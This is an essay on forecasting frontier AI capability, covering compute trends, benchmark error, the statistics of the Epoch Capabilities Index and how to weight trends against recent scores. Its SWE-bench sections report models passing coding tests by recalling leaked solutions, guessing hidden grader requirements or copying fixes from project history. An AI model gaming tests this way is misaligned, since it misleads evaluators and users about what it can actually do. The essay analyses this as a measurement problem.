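Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer, which can't continue forever. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by about 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Runs longer than a year are unlikely under present conditions. If runs stopped lengthening but other trends continued, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

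Construction plans let forecasters check part of the compute trend in advance. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate the record would reach the equivalent of about six million H100s by January 2028, while Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so any larger site that will be ready by then is probably already under construction.

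Money is less likely to be the first limit on compute growth. Anthropic's annual revenue was running below $9 billion when it announced a plan under which investors lent nearly $50 billion for data centres and chips it would use. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from this that financing probably won't hold back compute growth in the near term. However, suppliers guaranteed much of the debt, so the loans are weaker evidence of investors' confidence in Anthropic itself.

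### How the AI Futures Project chose its trend

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, compared several kinds of extrapolation before building its next forecasting model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will be able to replace all of an AI company's programmers, a milestone called the Automated Coder.

The simplest method is to extrapolate the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project gives this method some weight but does not base its forecast on it, because revenue trends change often and nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

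Revenue in 2026 supports the first objection. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's had only tripled in the year to August, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. A forecaster could have justified very different growth rates by choosing a different company or starting month.

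The second method estimates how much compute AGI needs by comparison with the human brain, then predicts when companies will have that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a brain-sized system and got a median date of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson originally gave 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

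The AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good record, but it prefers benchmarks because AI systems now perform well enough that their results are better evidence than the brain of how much compute is needed. Its model extends METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder requires, then uses forecasts of compute, researchers and algorithmic progress to estimate when a company will reach that level.

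The model adjusts METR's straight-line trend for limits on chips, investment, energy and staff, which could slow progress, and for AI that helps with research, which could speed it up. The project also expects each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth could never reach.

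This last choice has a large effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, got 2029 for the Automated Coder with his preferred settings. Replacing the accelerating trend with a plain exponential one, and changing nothing else, moved the date to 2034. Using a doubling time of about four months, closer to the recent pace, brought it back to 2030.

### How uncertain is the prior?

A forecaster who uses a compute trend needs an error variance for it, like P for the election fundamentals. The spread of outcomes from a single model usually understates that variance.

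Part of the uncertainty comes from parameters that forecasters estimate from limited data. Over three years, compute increases 64-fold if it grows fourfold a year and 216-fold if it grows sixfold. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, with their values for γ and λ/β, that difference changes the time horizon about threefold, which is about 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months. The error is moderate over three years but grows with the lead time.

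Choosing a different model can change the forecast more. With its median settings, the AI Futures Project's previous model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and its new one gives December 2031. About one year of the difference comes from new parameter estimates, two from a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from including the compute that experiments need. The project's researchers say these improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

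Eli Lifland, another of the project's researchers, also allows for undiscovered mistakes. With the model, his median for full automation of coding was late 2030, but his own forecast is mid-2032, partly because the earlier model contained simple errors. His 90th percentile is 2085, compared with 2062 from the model. Lauderdale and Linzer widened the intervals around election fundamentals for similar reasons.

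Algorithmic progress is the least certain part because nobody measures it directly. Whitfill and colleagues calculate it as the growth that compute doesn't explain. With γ at 0.454, a time horizon that grows 3.3-fold a year requires effective compute to grow almost 14-fold. If training compute grows fourfold, algorithms must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. Any error in the time horizons, γ or the compute estimates therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

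Their full calculation gives algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. If compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms would supply a third of the growth in effective compute at the bottom of that range and nearly three quarters at the top. Forecasters who agree on how much companies will spend on chips could therefore still disagree about whether most of the progress will come from compute or from algorithms.

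## How noisy are benchmark results, and which errors do not average out?

To combine a trend with the latest benchmark scores, a forecaster needs an error variance for each. Like polls, benchmark scores have both sampling error (S in the election formula) and systematic error (B), and for some of the best-known benchmarks the systematic error is much larger.

### What more questions can fix

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions on a 500-question benchmark correctly. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the error would take 2,000 questions, and many benchmarks have fewer than 500. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has 198, so a score of 77% has a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on it with different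 prompts and amounts of randomness. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions those differences were not statistically significant.

The formula treats the questions as a random sample of all possible questions, which suits a forecaster estimating latent capability. But if a forecast resolves on the score itself, the choice of questions is not a source of error, and only the variation between runs of the same test matters. Scores vary between runs because language models choose their words partly at random. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) puts this variation at one to three points, which testers can reduce by averaging several runs.

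### Errors that stay

The table lists the main errors in benchmark scores and the closest polling equivalent of each. Only sampling error shrinks reliably as testers add questions.

| Error | How it arises | Polling counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Too few questions or runs | Too few respondents |
| Elicitation | Testers use different prompts, tools or computing budgets | House effects |
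| Selective reporting | Developers publish their best results | Campaigns release only their favourable private polls |
| Faulty items | Graders reject right answers or accept wrong ones | Badly worded questions |
| Contamination | The model saw the answers during training | None |
| Saturation | Strong models all score close to the maximum | None |
| Version changes | The test's makers change its questions or scoring | Pollsters change how they weight their samples |

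When a model works as an agent, elicitation can easily affect its score more than sampling error does. An agent needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and passes back the results. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Adding questions would not average out this effect, because the scaffold affects the model's work on all of them.

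Scores also depend on how the model is accessed. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, which tests how agents deal with a simulated user, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. When Epoch AI tried several open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. Hosts had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. A new open model's score may therefore be least reliable just after release, when a forecaster close to a deadline most wants to use it.

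Election modellers can estimate house effects because many firms poll the same race. AI developers mostly test their own models with their own scaffolds, so outsiders have trouble telling a better model from better tools. Developers also change their methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* finds that only two scores in a table of SWE-bench Verified results from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, those for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, are comparable. When OpenAI tested models on a mathematics competition by majority vote, it used 64 attempts for o1 and 8 for o3.

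Selective reporting is harder to measure, because outsiders don't see the results a company leaves out. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested, which is somewhat reassuring about the scores companies publish. But with 198 questions, a gap has to reach five or six points to be significant, and the comparison can't show which other benchmarks a company ran but didn't report.

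### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue that programmers had fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the old code and a description of the issue, and its solution has to pass hidden tests. OpenAI had hired engineers to remove bad problems from an earlier version, with three experts reviewing each one. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability.

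On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the description did not mention, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that were not in the description.

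That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 have no faults. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, given on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, was 5–10%. If the 82 were impossible to solve, no model could score above 83.6%. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 87%, which is above that ceiling, so their six-point miss may be due as much to faults in the test as to the models' abilities.

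But some models were solving problems that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI identified 31 that GPT-5.2 had solved. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or descriptions for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number.

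Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9%, so OpenAI was dismissing a test on which a rival was doing well. However, OpenAI found the same contamination in its own models, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination adds. Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, so many combinations of the two could produce a score of 80.9%. Polling has no similar problem, because reading the questionnaire in advance does not change the vote a person reports.

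A passing score may also overstate the quality of the work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed solutions that the automatic grader had accepted, and they would not have added many of them to their software. Epoch AI's own scores rose significantly in February 2026 because it upgraded its scaffold and raised its limits on how much text a model could process. Combining its old and new scores in one series would make this change in method look like a jump in capability.

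OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. A separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% are unsolvable.

If 30% of the problems were unsolvable, no model could score above 70%, yet one scored 80%. This is partly because some broken problems are too easy, with tests that accept incomplete solutions. But OpenAI's automated review put only 4% of the benchmark in that category, and its human reviewers put 9% there, so models must also have passed some tests by guessing or remembering what the hidden graders required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports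 that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding models that copied solutions from the projects' stored history.

### How the ECI turns scores into capability

The current version of the Epoch Capabilities Index uses 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, with SWE-bench Verified still among them. The statistical model comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

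$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A single fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores alone.

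The curve explains why saturation is so damaging. On a benchmark with n questions, sampling error in the score p produces an error in the estimated capability of about

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 500 questions and a slope of 0.08, the standard error is 1.1 ECI points for a model that scores 50%, 2.6 for one that scores 95% and 5.6 for one that scores 99%. Faulty questions cause even larger errors for high-scoring models. If every answer to a tenth of the questions is marked wrong, a model that should score 50% gets 45%, and on this curve it looks 2.5 ECI points weaker than it is. A model that should score 95% gets 85.5% and looks almost 15 points weaker, which is a year of progress at the current trend. Epoch AI therefore rescales scores when it knows a benchmark's error rate. It did so for the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, about 40%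 of which turned out to be faulty.

Benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so the benchmark used in a two-year forecast can easily saturate before the forecast comes due. Polls don't have this problem, because a poll and an election both measure share of the vote. Test makers could delay saturation by spreading their questions over a wider range of difficulty, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that this leaves fewer questions at each level and makes the results noisier.

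Real scores scatter around the curve, and the ECI gives each benchmark its own noise level, σ. The standard deviation of a score is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu_{m,b}(1-\mu_{m,b})}$$

which equals σ when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Sampling error has the same shape. On its own, it would make σ equal to 1/(2√n), or 2.2 points for 500 questions. Epoch AI's initial assumption, before it uses any data, is centred on ten points, as if a typical benchmark had 25 questions. The fit then adjusts this for each benchmark according to how far models' scores fall from its curve. The noise level therefore also covers differences in scaffolds and models that happen to be unusually good or bad at one test.

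### What the intervals cover

Epoch AI has used a Bayesian version of this model since a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry on 4 November 2026. As in Linzer's election model, the computer draws many plausible sets of values, in this case for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's ECI is the average of its draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The earlier version, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* still uses in part, found the single best fit by least squares and measured uncertainty by resampling the scores.

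Epoch AI then converts each draw to the published scale, which amounts to

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

The conversion sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exactly 130 and GPT-5 to exactly 150 in every draw, so these two anchor models have no intervals. Epoch AI doesn't know their capabilities any better than those of similar models. The conversion moves the uncertainty about the anchors into the intervals of all the other models.

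Models far from the anchors tend to have wider intervals. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, before the Bayesian version, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 with an interval 2.3 points wide. Claude Fable 5, which then held the record at 162.5, had an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Its width of 6.4 points equals more than five months of progress at the trend rate. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both within 1.5 points of the record, so the data are not enough to tell which of the three was the most capable.

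Noise biases estimates of the frontier upward, because a record is the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose three models are equally capable and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of two points, about what Fable 5's interval implies. The highest score will on average be 1.7 points above their true capability. If the models share some of their errors, the bias is smaller but doesn't disappear. Epoch AI adds to it by taking each model's best result on each benchmark across different settings, to measure the upper end of what the model can do. Election forecasters avoid this bias by averaging polls rather than picking the one with the largest lead.

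### What the intervals leave out

The ECI's model assumes that noise is independent across benchmarks. It has no term for an error shared by all of one AI model's scores, whereas *The Economist*'s election model includes *e* for shared error. Suppose a company tunes an AI model to popular tests, raising its score by five points on every benchmark where it would otherwise have scored 50%. With a slope of 0.08, its ECI rises by 2.5 points, equal to two months of trend growth. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind narrows the interval but does not remove this error.

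Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more heavily for benchmarks than other companies do. If so, the ECI understates the lead of closed models. Like the ECI, Linzer's method had no term for shared error. This made it overconfident about Senate races, but in that case official vote counts revealed the problem.

The intervals also assume that one number can describe a model's ability. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) tests that assumption by putting humans on the same scale. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of difficulty works for both. The lab instead fitted four abilities, which it called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning,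 agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-ability version.

It was also less stable. Only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, and the fit did not settle on one set of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of ten runs placed some of the human groups differently, which shifted the dates when AI would overtake them by anywhere from a few months to years. A forecaster interested in one kind of work therefore has to choose between an index that averages it with other kinds and a separate estimate based on very few scores.

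The spacing of the ECI scale also comes from an assumption. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the distance between two scores depends on how the test's designers chose to model ability. If Epoch AI replaced the logistic curve with another S-shaped one, models would probably keep roughly the same order, but the gaps between them could change, and a trend that is straight on the present scale might bend. Epoch AI's interval for the next record assumes a straight trend and doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of curve.

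### How much do benchmarks overlap?

Fifty-nine benchmarks would be strong evidence if each one added new information. To test how much new information benchmarks add, Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the rest.

The best predictions came from a method that gave each model just two numbers and each benchmark a weight for each number. In the complete parts of the data, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The median error in predicting a hidden score was 4.6 points. Given results from only five well-chosen benchmarks, the method predicted a model's other published scores with a median error of 3.9 points. For 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.8 points when the method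 used only data from before each release and five of the new model's scores.

Differences in how people run the tests produce errors at least that large. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work in which different testing software moved a score by more than five points. So once a forecaster has seen five varied scores, a typical sixth adds little. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also note that their data mix companies' own results with independent ones, obtained in different ways. They add that their method predicts the score that would be publicly reported, which may differ from the result of a controlled test.

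Benchmarks may overlap because they all reflect the same underlying ability, as forecasters hope, or because companies tune their models to all of them at once. Correlations between scores can't distinguish these causes, just as agreement between polls can't show whether they all lean the same way. If the benchmarks' errors had a correlation of only 0.2, 59 benchmarks would be worth fewer than five independent ones, by the formula used earlier for American states.

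### An audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts

Forecasters need data on both compute and capability for the same systems to link the two. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, searched public records up to 12 August 2026 and found that only seven of 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

Open-weight and closed systems tend to lack different data. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Among the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. The missing data are therefore mostly about the newest and strongest models, which forecasters would most like to include. The seven complete cases are clustered in time, so even a smooth line through them can't show whether compute, algorithms or something else produced the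 gains.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. Costa, the audit's only author, selected the 62 systems partly because they had the records needed to compare compute with capability, so the percentages describe that selection and not all AI research. The 52 results also correspond to two success rates, 50% and 80%, for each of the 26 systems. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58%.

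Depending on one programme is still a weakness, because a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all of its results. The ECI is no longer a fully independent check on METR's results, because its inputs now include them.

METR has also changed how it measures time horizons, moving from version 1.0 to version 1.1. Costa compared the seven systems that had results on both versions, using base-2 logarithms so that one unit is a doubling. If the new version had changed every horizon by the same percentage, the slope of the new results against the old would be 1. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months with no change in the models. At the ends of the interval, it would be 6.9 or 5.0 months.

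Seven systems are too few to measure the link well. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size can reliably detect a departure from a slope of 1 only if it is about 25% or larger, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, although they contain errors too. Until METR or someone else tests many more models on both versions, a forecaster who joins old horizons to new ones may mistake some of the effect of changing the test for faster progress.

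## How should the weights change as an AI deadline approaches?

The formula that weights polls against fundamentals carries over to AI with few changes. The trend takes the place of the fundamentals. In place of a poll average, the forecaster takes the best current score and adds the growth expected before the deadline. With F for the current frontier score, g for growth per year and t for the lead time in years, the recent evidence gives a forecast of F + gt. The trend gives T, the height of the fitted line on the deadline. The combined forecast, and the weight w on the recent evidence, are

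$$w(F + gt) + (1-w)T, \qquad w = \frac{P}{P+S+B+Dt}$$

P is the error variance of the trend forecast. S is the variance of the sampling error in the current score, B is the variance of the systematic error in that score, and D is the variance that drift adds each year.

If both forecasts assume the same growth rate, they differ only by today's gap between the line and the frontier, and the weight w is the share of that gap that the forecaster expects to last until the deadline. If the frontier is three points below the line today and w is 70%, the forecast for the deadline is 2.1 points below the line.

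### Weights in ECI points

The illustrative standard deviations used here are 5 ECI points for the trend forecast, 2 for sampling error, 1.5 for systematic error, and 4 for drift over a year. Drift grows with the square root of time, so it is 2 points over three months. The sampling error is close to what Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implied, and the other values are guesses. The table shows the weight on the recent evidence, with half and double the drift for comparison.

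| Lead time | Drift of 2 points over a year | Drift of 4 points | Drift of 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 71% | 53% | 26% |
| Three months | 78% | 71% | 53% |
| One month | 79% | 77% | 68% |
| At the deadline | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle column, the standard deviation of the combined forecast falls from 3.4 points one year before the deadline to 2.2 points at the deadline. Doubling the drift has the same effect on the weight as quadrupling the lead time. At the deadline, the weight is 80% in every column because no time is left for drift.

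We can roughly check the drift against Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, which lists 13 records from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5 in June 2026. The line through them rises 14.2 points a year. If we subtract that growth from the 12 steps between records and treat everything left over as drift, the drift has a standard deviation of 4.0 points over a year.

The true drift was probably smaller, because some of the leftover variation is measurement error. Steps larger than the trend tended to alternate with smaller ones, switching in nine of the 11 consecutive pairs. Pure drift would produce a switch about half the time, and independent measurement errors around a steady line about two thirds. Twelve steps are too few to separate the two causes, but the pattern fits the left and middle columns better than the right.

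The trend's own error, P, is harder to estimate. If the line simply continued, its height on 9 November 2026 would have a standard error of only 0.8 points. With P that small, the recent evidence would get less than 10% of the weight even at the deadline. Epoch AI publishes a wider interval, which it computes by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores and adding the scatter of individual models around each line. For the end of 2026, this interval corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3 points, which gives the recent evidence about 60% of the weight at the deadline.

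Using 5 points allows for a change in the trend itself, which neither calculation includes. Election forecasters can estimate P from how well the fundamentals predicted about 16 past elections, but the ECI has had only one trend since reasoning models appeared. In AI, P also grows with lead time. The 90% interval around Epoch AI's line widens from 8.0 points in June 2026 to 10.1 in December, while the error of an election fundamentals forecast stays the same until new economic data arrive. The weights in the table use a fixed P, so they probably fall too steeply at long lead times.

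### Questions that resolve on the benchmark

Many AI forecast questions resolve to a published score, so the benchmark's systematic error is part of the answer. If a company gains two ECI points by tuning its model to popular tests, the resolution value also rises by two points. Luck counts too, because the question resolves to the record even if noise has inflated it.

The forecaster can therefore drop S and B from the formula, which leaves w = P/(P + Dt). With the same values for P and D, the weights become:

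| Lead time | Question about latent capability | Question about the published score |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 53% | 61% |
| Three months | 71% | 86% |
| One month | 77% | 95% |
| At the deadline | 80% | 100% |

In elections, the closest equivalent is a bet on the final polling average instead of the vote. The bettor can ignore the possibility that all the polls are wrong.

The wording of a question can change the right forecast even when the evidence stays the same. On 11 November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Forecasters have to allow for the other 28% when predicting which model is actually more capable, but not when predicting which has the higher published score.

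In Hong's test, the two models at the top of the ECI fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so someone forecasting when a model will meet that standard should give little weight to the latest ECI score. Moving that weight to the ECI trend wouldn't help, because the trend comes from the same benchmarks. The forecaster needs evidence from tests of real work, or a much wider interval.

A published score can also change before the question resolves. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can change another's score. It also says it may revisit the two models that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

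Scores far above GPT-5 are especially sensitive to refitting. Astra's original score of 166 was 36 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, or 1.8 times the distance between the two fixed models. If a refit shrinks the estimated distance between the fixed models by 8% but leaves Astra's estimated lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet unchanged, Astra's score rises by about three points to 169. Its score did rise by that much in autumn 2026, though possibly for a different reason.

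Perfect scores on individual benchmarks are also difficult to fit, because no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100% on the ECI's curve. Epoch AI therefore replaces them with 99.9% before fitting. On the curve for ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99.9% requires a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% requires 22. The full fit uses many benchmarks, which reduces the effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement value still affects the index.

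The resolution rule for Manifold's question on the highest ECI score of 2026 covers changes to the index. If Epoch AI revises its method, rescales the index or changes the benchmarks, the resolver uses the official scores at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores changes, the resolver may adjust them to be comparable with the old ones. A forecaster should treat possible revisions as extra drift that lasts until the resolver reads the score. The resolver's judgment about what counts as a change of meaning is a small part of the remaining risk.

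### A frontier that moves in steps

The random walk in the formula moves a little every day, up or down. The AI frontier stays flat until a company releases a better model, then jumps. It can't fall unless Epoch AI revises its scores.

This matters most when the deadline is close. When Fable 5.2 scored 174, the year-end question had 50 days left. The formula for published scores gives 92% of the weight to 174 plus growth and 8% to the old trend line. The combined forecast is about 175.4 with a standard deviation of 1.4, which implies a 15% chance that the final score is below 174. The forecaster should move that 15% to exactly 174, the result if nobody sets another record.

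The chance of no new record is usually much higher than 15% near a deadline. Epoch AI's 13 records came 53 days apart on average, with gaps of 16 to 104 days. If records arrived at random at that rate, the chance of no record would be 18% over three months and 57% over one month. On 5 December, with 26 days left in the year, it would be about 61%.

A forecast for the last month should therefore combine a large probability that the frontier stays where it is with a range of higher scores in case a stronger model appears. Expected growth of 1.2 points in a month is a fair average of the two outcomes, but an increase of exactly that size is unlikely. The average record in Epoch AI's table raised the frontier by 2.2 points, and Fable 5.2 raised it by five.

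Because the frontier rises in steps, it usually sits below the trend line. Epoch AI fits the line to records on their release days, so the line keeps rising between records while the frontier stays flat. From September 2024 to June 2026, the frontier averaged about one point below the line. A forecast of the frontier on a fixed date should therefore start about a point below the line, but a forecast of the next record on its release day should use the line itself.

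Companies keep improving models they haven't released, so a flat frontier score doesn't mean progress has stopped. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes work the new model did before its 9 November launch, including difficult software migrations for the company's engineers and a 30-hour formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's staff therefore had evidence about the next frontier score that outside forecasters lacked.

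The same gap existed in December. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) cites an Anthropic post about an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the ECI. Fable 5.2, the best public model on that scale, scored 179.4. If points on Anthropic's version are spaced similarly to points on the original ECI, the 6.9-point difference is about six months of growth at the trend rate.

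For the year-end question, much of the remaining uncertainty about capability therefore becomes uncertainty about a release date. Anthropic could have a much stronger model and still leave the answer at 174 by not releasing it until January. Epoch AI also needs time to test a new model, because it gives an ECI only to models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. A model released on 30 December might not have an ECI by the deadline.

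The AI companies that know most about the next benchmark score also decide when to publish it. Close to the deadline, a forecaster may therefore learn more from signs of an upcoming release than from another benchmark result. Election forecasting has no good equivalent, because campaigns have private polls but can't choose when the votes are counted.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula assumes that the errors in the trend and the latest score are unrelated. In Epoch AI's data they can't be, because the latest record is one of the points that determine the line. For such cases J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published in 1969 the weight that also applies when polls and fundamentals share errors:

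$$w = \frac{P-C}{P+V-2C}$$

Here V is S + B + Dt, and C is the covariance between the two errors. This covariance adds 2w(1 − w)C to the variance of the combined forecast.

We can estimate C for the illustrative values. In Epoch AI's table, raising Fable 5's score by one point raises the line's height on 9 November by 0.34 points. Multiplying 0.34 by the sampling variance of 4 gives a covariance of about 1.4. If the benchmarks also overstate every recent model by the same amount, the line and the latest score are both too high by that amount, so this systematic error adds the full value of B, 2.25, to the covariance. C is then about 3.6.

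| Lead time | Weight on recent evidence, C = 0 | Weight, C = 3.6 | Standard deviation, C = 0 | Standard deviation, C = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 53% | 53% | 3.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Three months | 71% | 76% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| One month | 77% | 84% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| At the deadline | 80% | 89% | 2.2 | 2.4 |

As with polls, the covariance shifts the weight towards the recent evidence, but using the wrong weight adds very little error. If a forecaster ignores the covariance and keeps the weight at 80% at the deadline, the forecast's true standard deviation is 2.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the best weight. The more serious mistake is to believe that the standard deviation is 2.2 and publish an interval that is too narrow.

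The two forecasts also share a growth rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the statistical method behind the ECI and used it for a simple three-year forecast. On their scale, the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about 13 ECI points a year when converted using the two models that fix the ECI scale, close to Epoch AI's later figure of 14.

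Their trend reached about 4.4 units by October 2028. Starting instead from the best score at the time, 2.65 for GPT-5, and adding three years of growth gives 4.3. The choice of starting point changes the forecast by about two months of progress. Over three years, uncertainty in the growth rate shifts the forecast by about seven months of progress in either direction, from either starting point. Over a horizon that long, a forecaster gains more from studying the growth rate than from adjusting the weights.

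The ECI avoids one possible source of double counting because its Bayesian model doesn't use release dates or compute, and starts by treating all capability levels across a wide range as equally likely. If it started from the assumption that newer AI models are better, Epoch AI's published score for a new model would already combine the trend with the test results. A forecaster who then combined that score with the trend would give the trend too much weight.

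A prior based on compute would share fewer errors with the latest benchmark score than a line through past scores does, because evidence about compute, such as satellite images of data centres, contains no benchmark errors. Some shared error returns when the forecaster uses older benchmark results to convert compute into capability, but the overlap is still likely to be smaller. Forecasters can also use compute to predict a slowdown before it appears in any model's score.

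### The forecast for 9 November 2026

Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 provide a real test case. The frontier was then 162.5, set by Fable 5 on 9 June, and the trend line was at 165.2. Several stronger models followed over the next ten weeks, ending with Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

Someone in September who wanted to forecast the frontier on 9 November could have made three simple calculations.

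| Method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Read the height of the trend line on 9 November | 167.9 | 6.1 points too low |
| Take the frontier on 1 September and add 69 days of growth | 165.2 | 8.8 points too low |
| Take Fable 5's score and add 153 days of growth from its release | 168.4 | 5.6 points too low |
| Outcome | 174 | |

With the illustrative values, the frontier carried forward from 1 September gets 89% of the weight and the trend line gets 11%, because the outcome is a published score. The resulting forecast is 165.5, with a 90% interval from 162.8 to 168.2, and it did worse than the trend line alone.

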